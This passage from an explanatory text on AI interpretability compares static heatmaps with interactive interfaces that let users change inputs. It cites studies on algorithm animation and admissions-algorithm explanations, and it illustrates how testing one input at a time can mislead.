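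Hundhausen, Douglas and Stasko (2002), in *A Meta-Study of Algorithm Visualization Effectiveness*, reviewed 24 experiments on algorithm animations and found mixed results. How students used an animation mattered more than what it showed. Animations tended to help when students had to do something with them, such as predicting the next step or working through their own data, and helped less reliably when students only watched.

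The comparison with AI models is imperfect, because a sorting algorithm follows a short rule that a student can learn completely, and no animation could make AlexNet that simple. But if people often learn little from watching an accurate and complete picture of a simple process, they are unlikely to learn more from an incomplete picture of a complicated one, such as a neural network.

### Changing the input

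Interaction can also supply information that no fixed picture contains. Users who can upload their own images can tell apart the two cat classifiers that had identical heatmaps. A slider that changes the brightness of a patch shows whether brightening it raises or lowers the output, which many heatmaps do not reliably show.

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) measured this benefit in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*. They asked 199 people to learn how an algorithm made university admissions decisions. Some used an interactive interface to change an applicant's details and see how the decision changed, while others saw a static explanation. The researchers also varied whether the interface revealed the algorithm's inner workings.

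Both interaction and a view of the inner workings improved people's understanding, which the researchers measured with test questions as well as self-ratings. Interaction was more effective but took more time. Trust in the algorithm's decisions did not depend on the interface or on how well people understood the algorithm. By contrast, lay people given text followed the AI more but did not become better at recognising its errors. Of the additions discussed here, interaction therefore has the clearest evidence that it informs people rather than persuades them.

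An admissions algorithm with a handful of inputs is much easier to explore than an image classifier. Ten features that can each be on or off give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and the pixels in a photograph allow vastly more. Nobody can try them all, so what people learn depends on which changes they choose.

Changing one input at a time is a sensible way to start, but it can mislead. For example, the small network that flags an order when the card and the delivery address do not match gives an output of 0 for a domestic card and a domestic address. If a person changes only the card or only the address to a foreign one, the output rises to 1. She might conclude that the network flags anything foreign, but if she changes both, the output is 0 again. Until she tries that, she could explore the network for some time, feel that she understood it, and still be wrong about every customer who uses a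 foreign card to send a parcel abroad.

A picture can help a user choose what to try. A heatmap highlighted the photographer's tag in horse photographs, so Lapuschkin and colleagues could test what the tag did instead of trying random changes. A user who has only the controls for changing a photograph may never think of the tag. The controls are still needed, because the heatmap doesn't show the results of such tests and the user would otherwise have to guess them.
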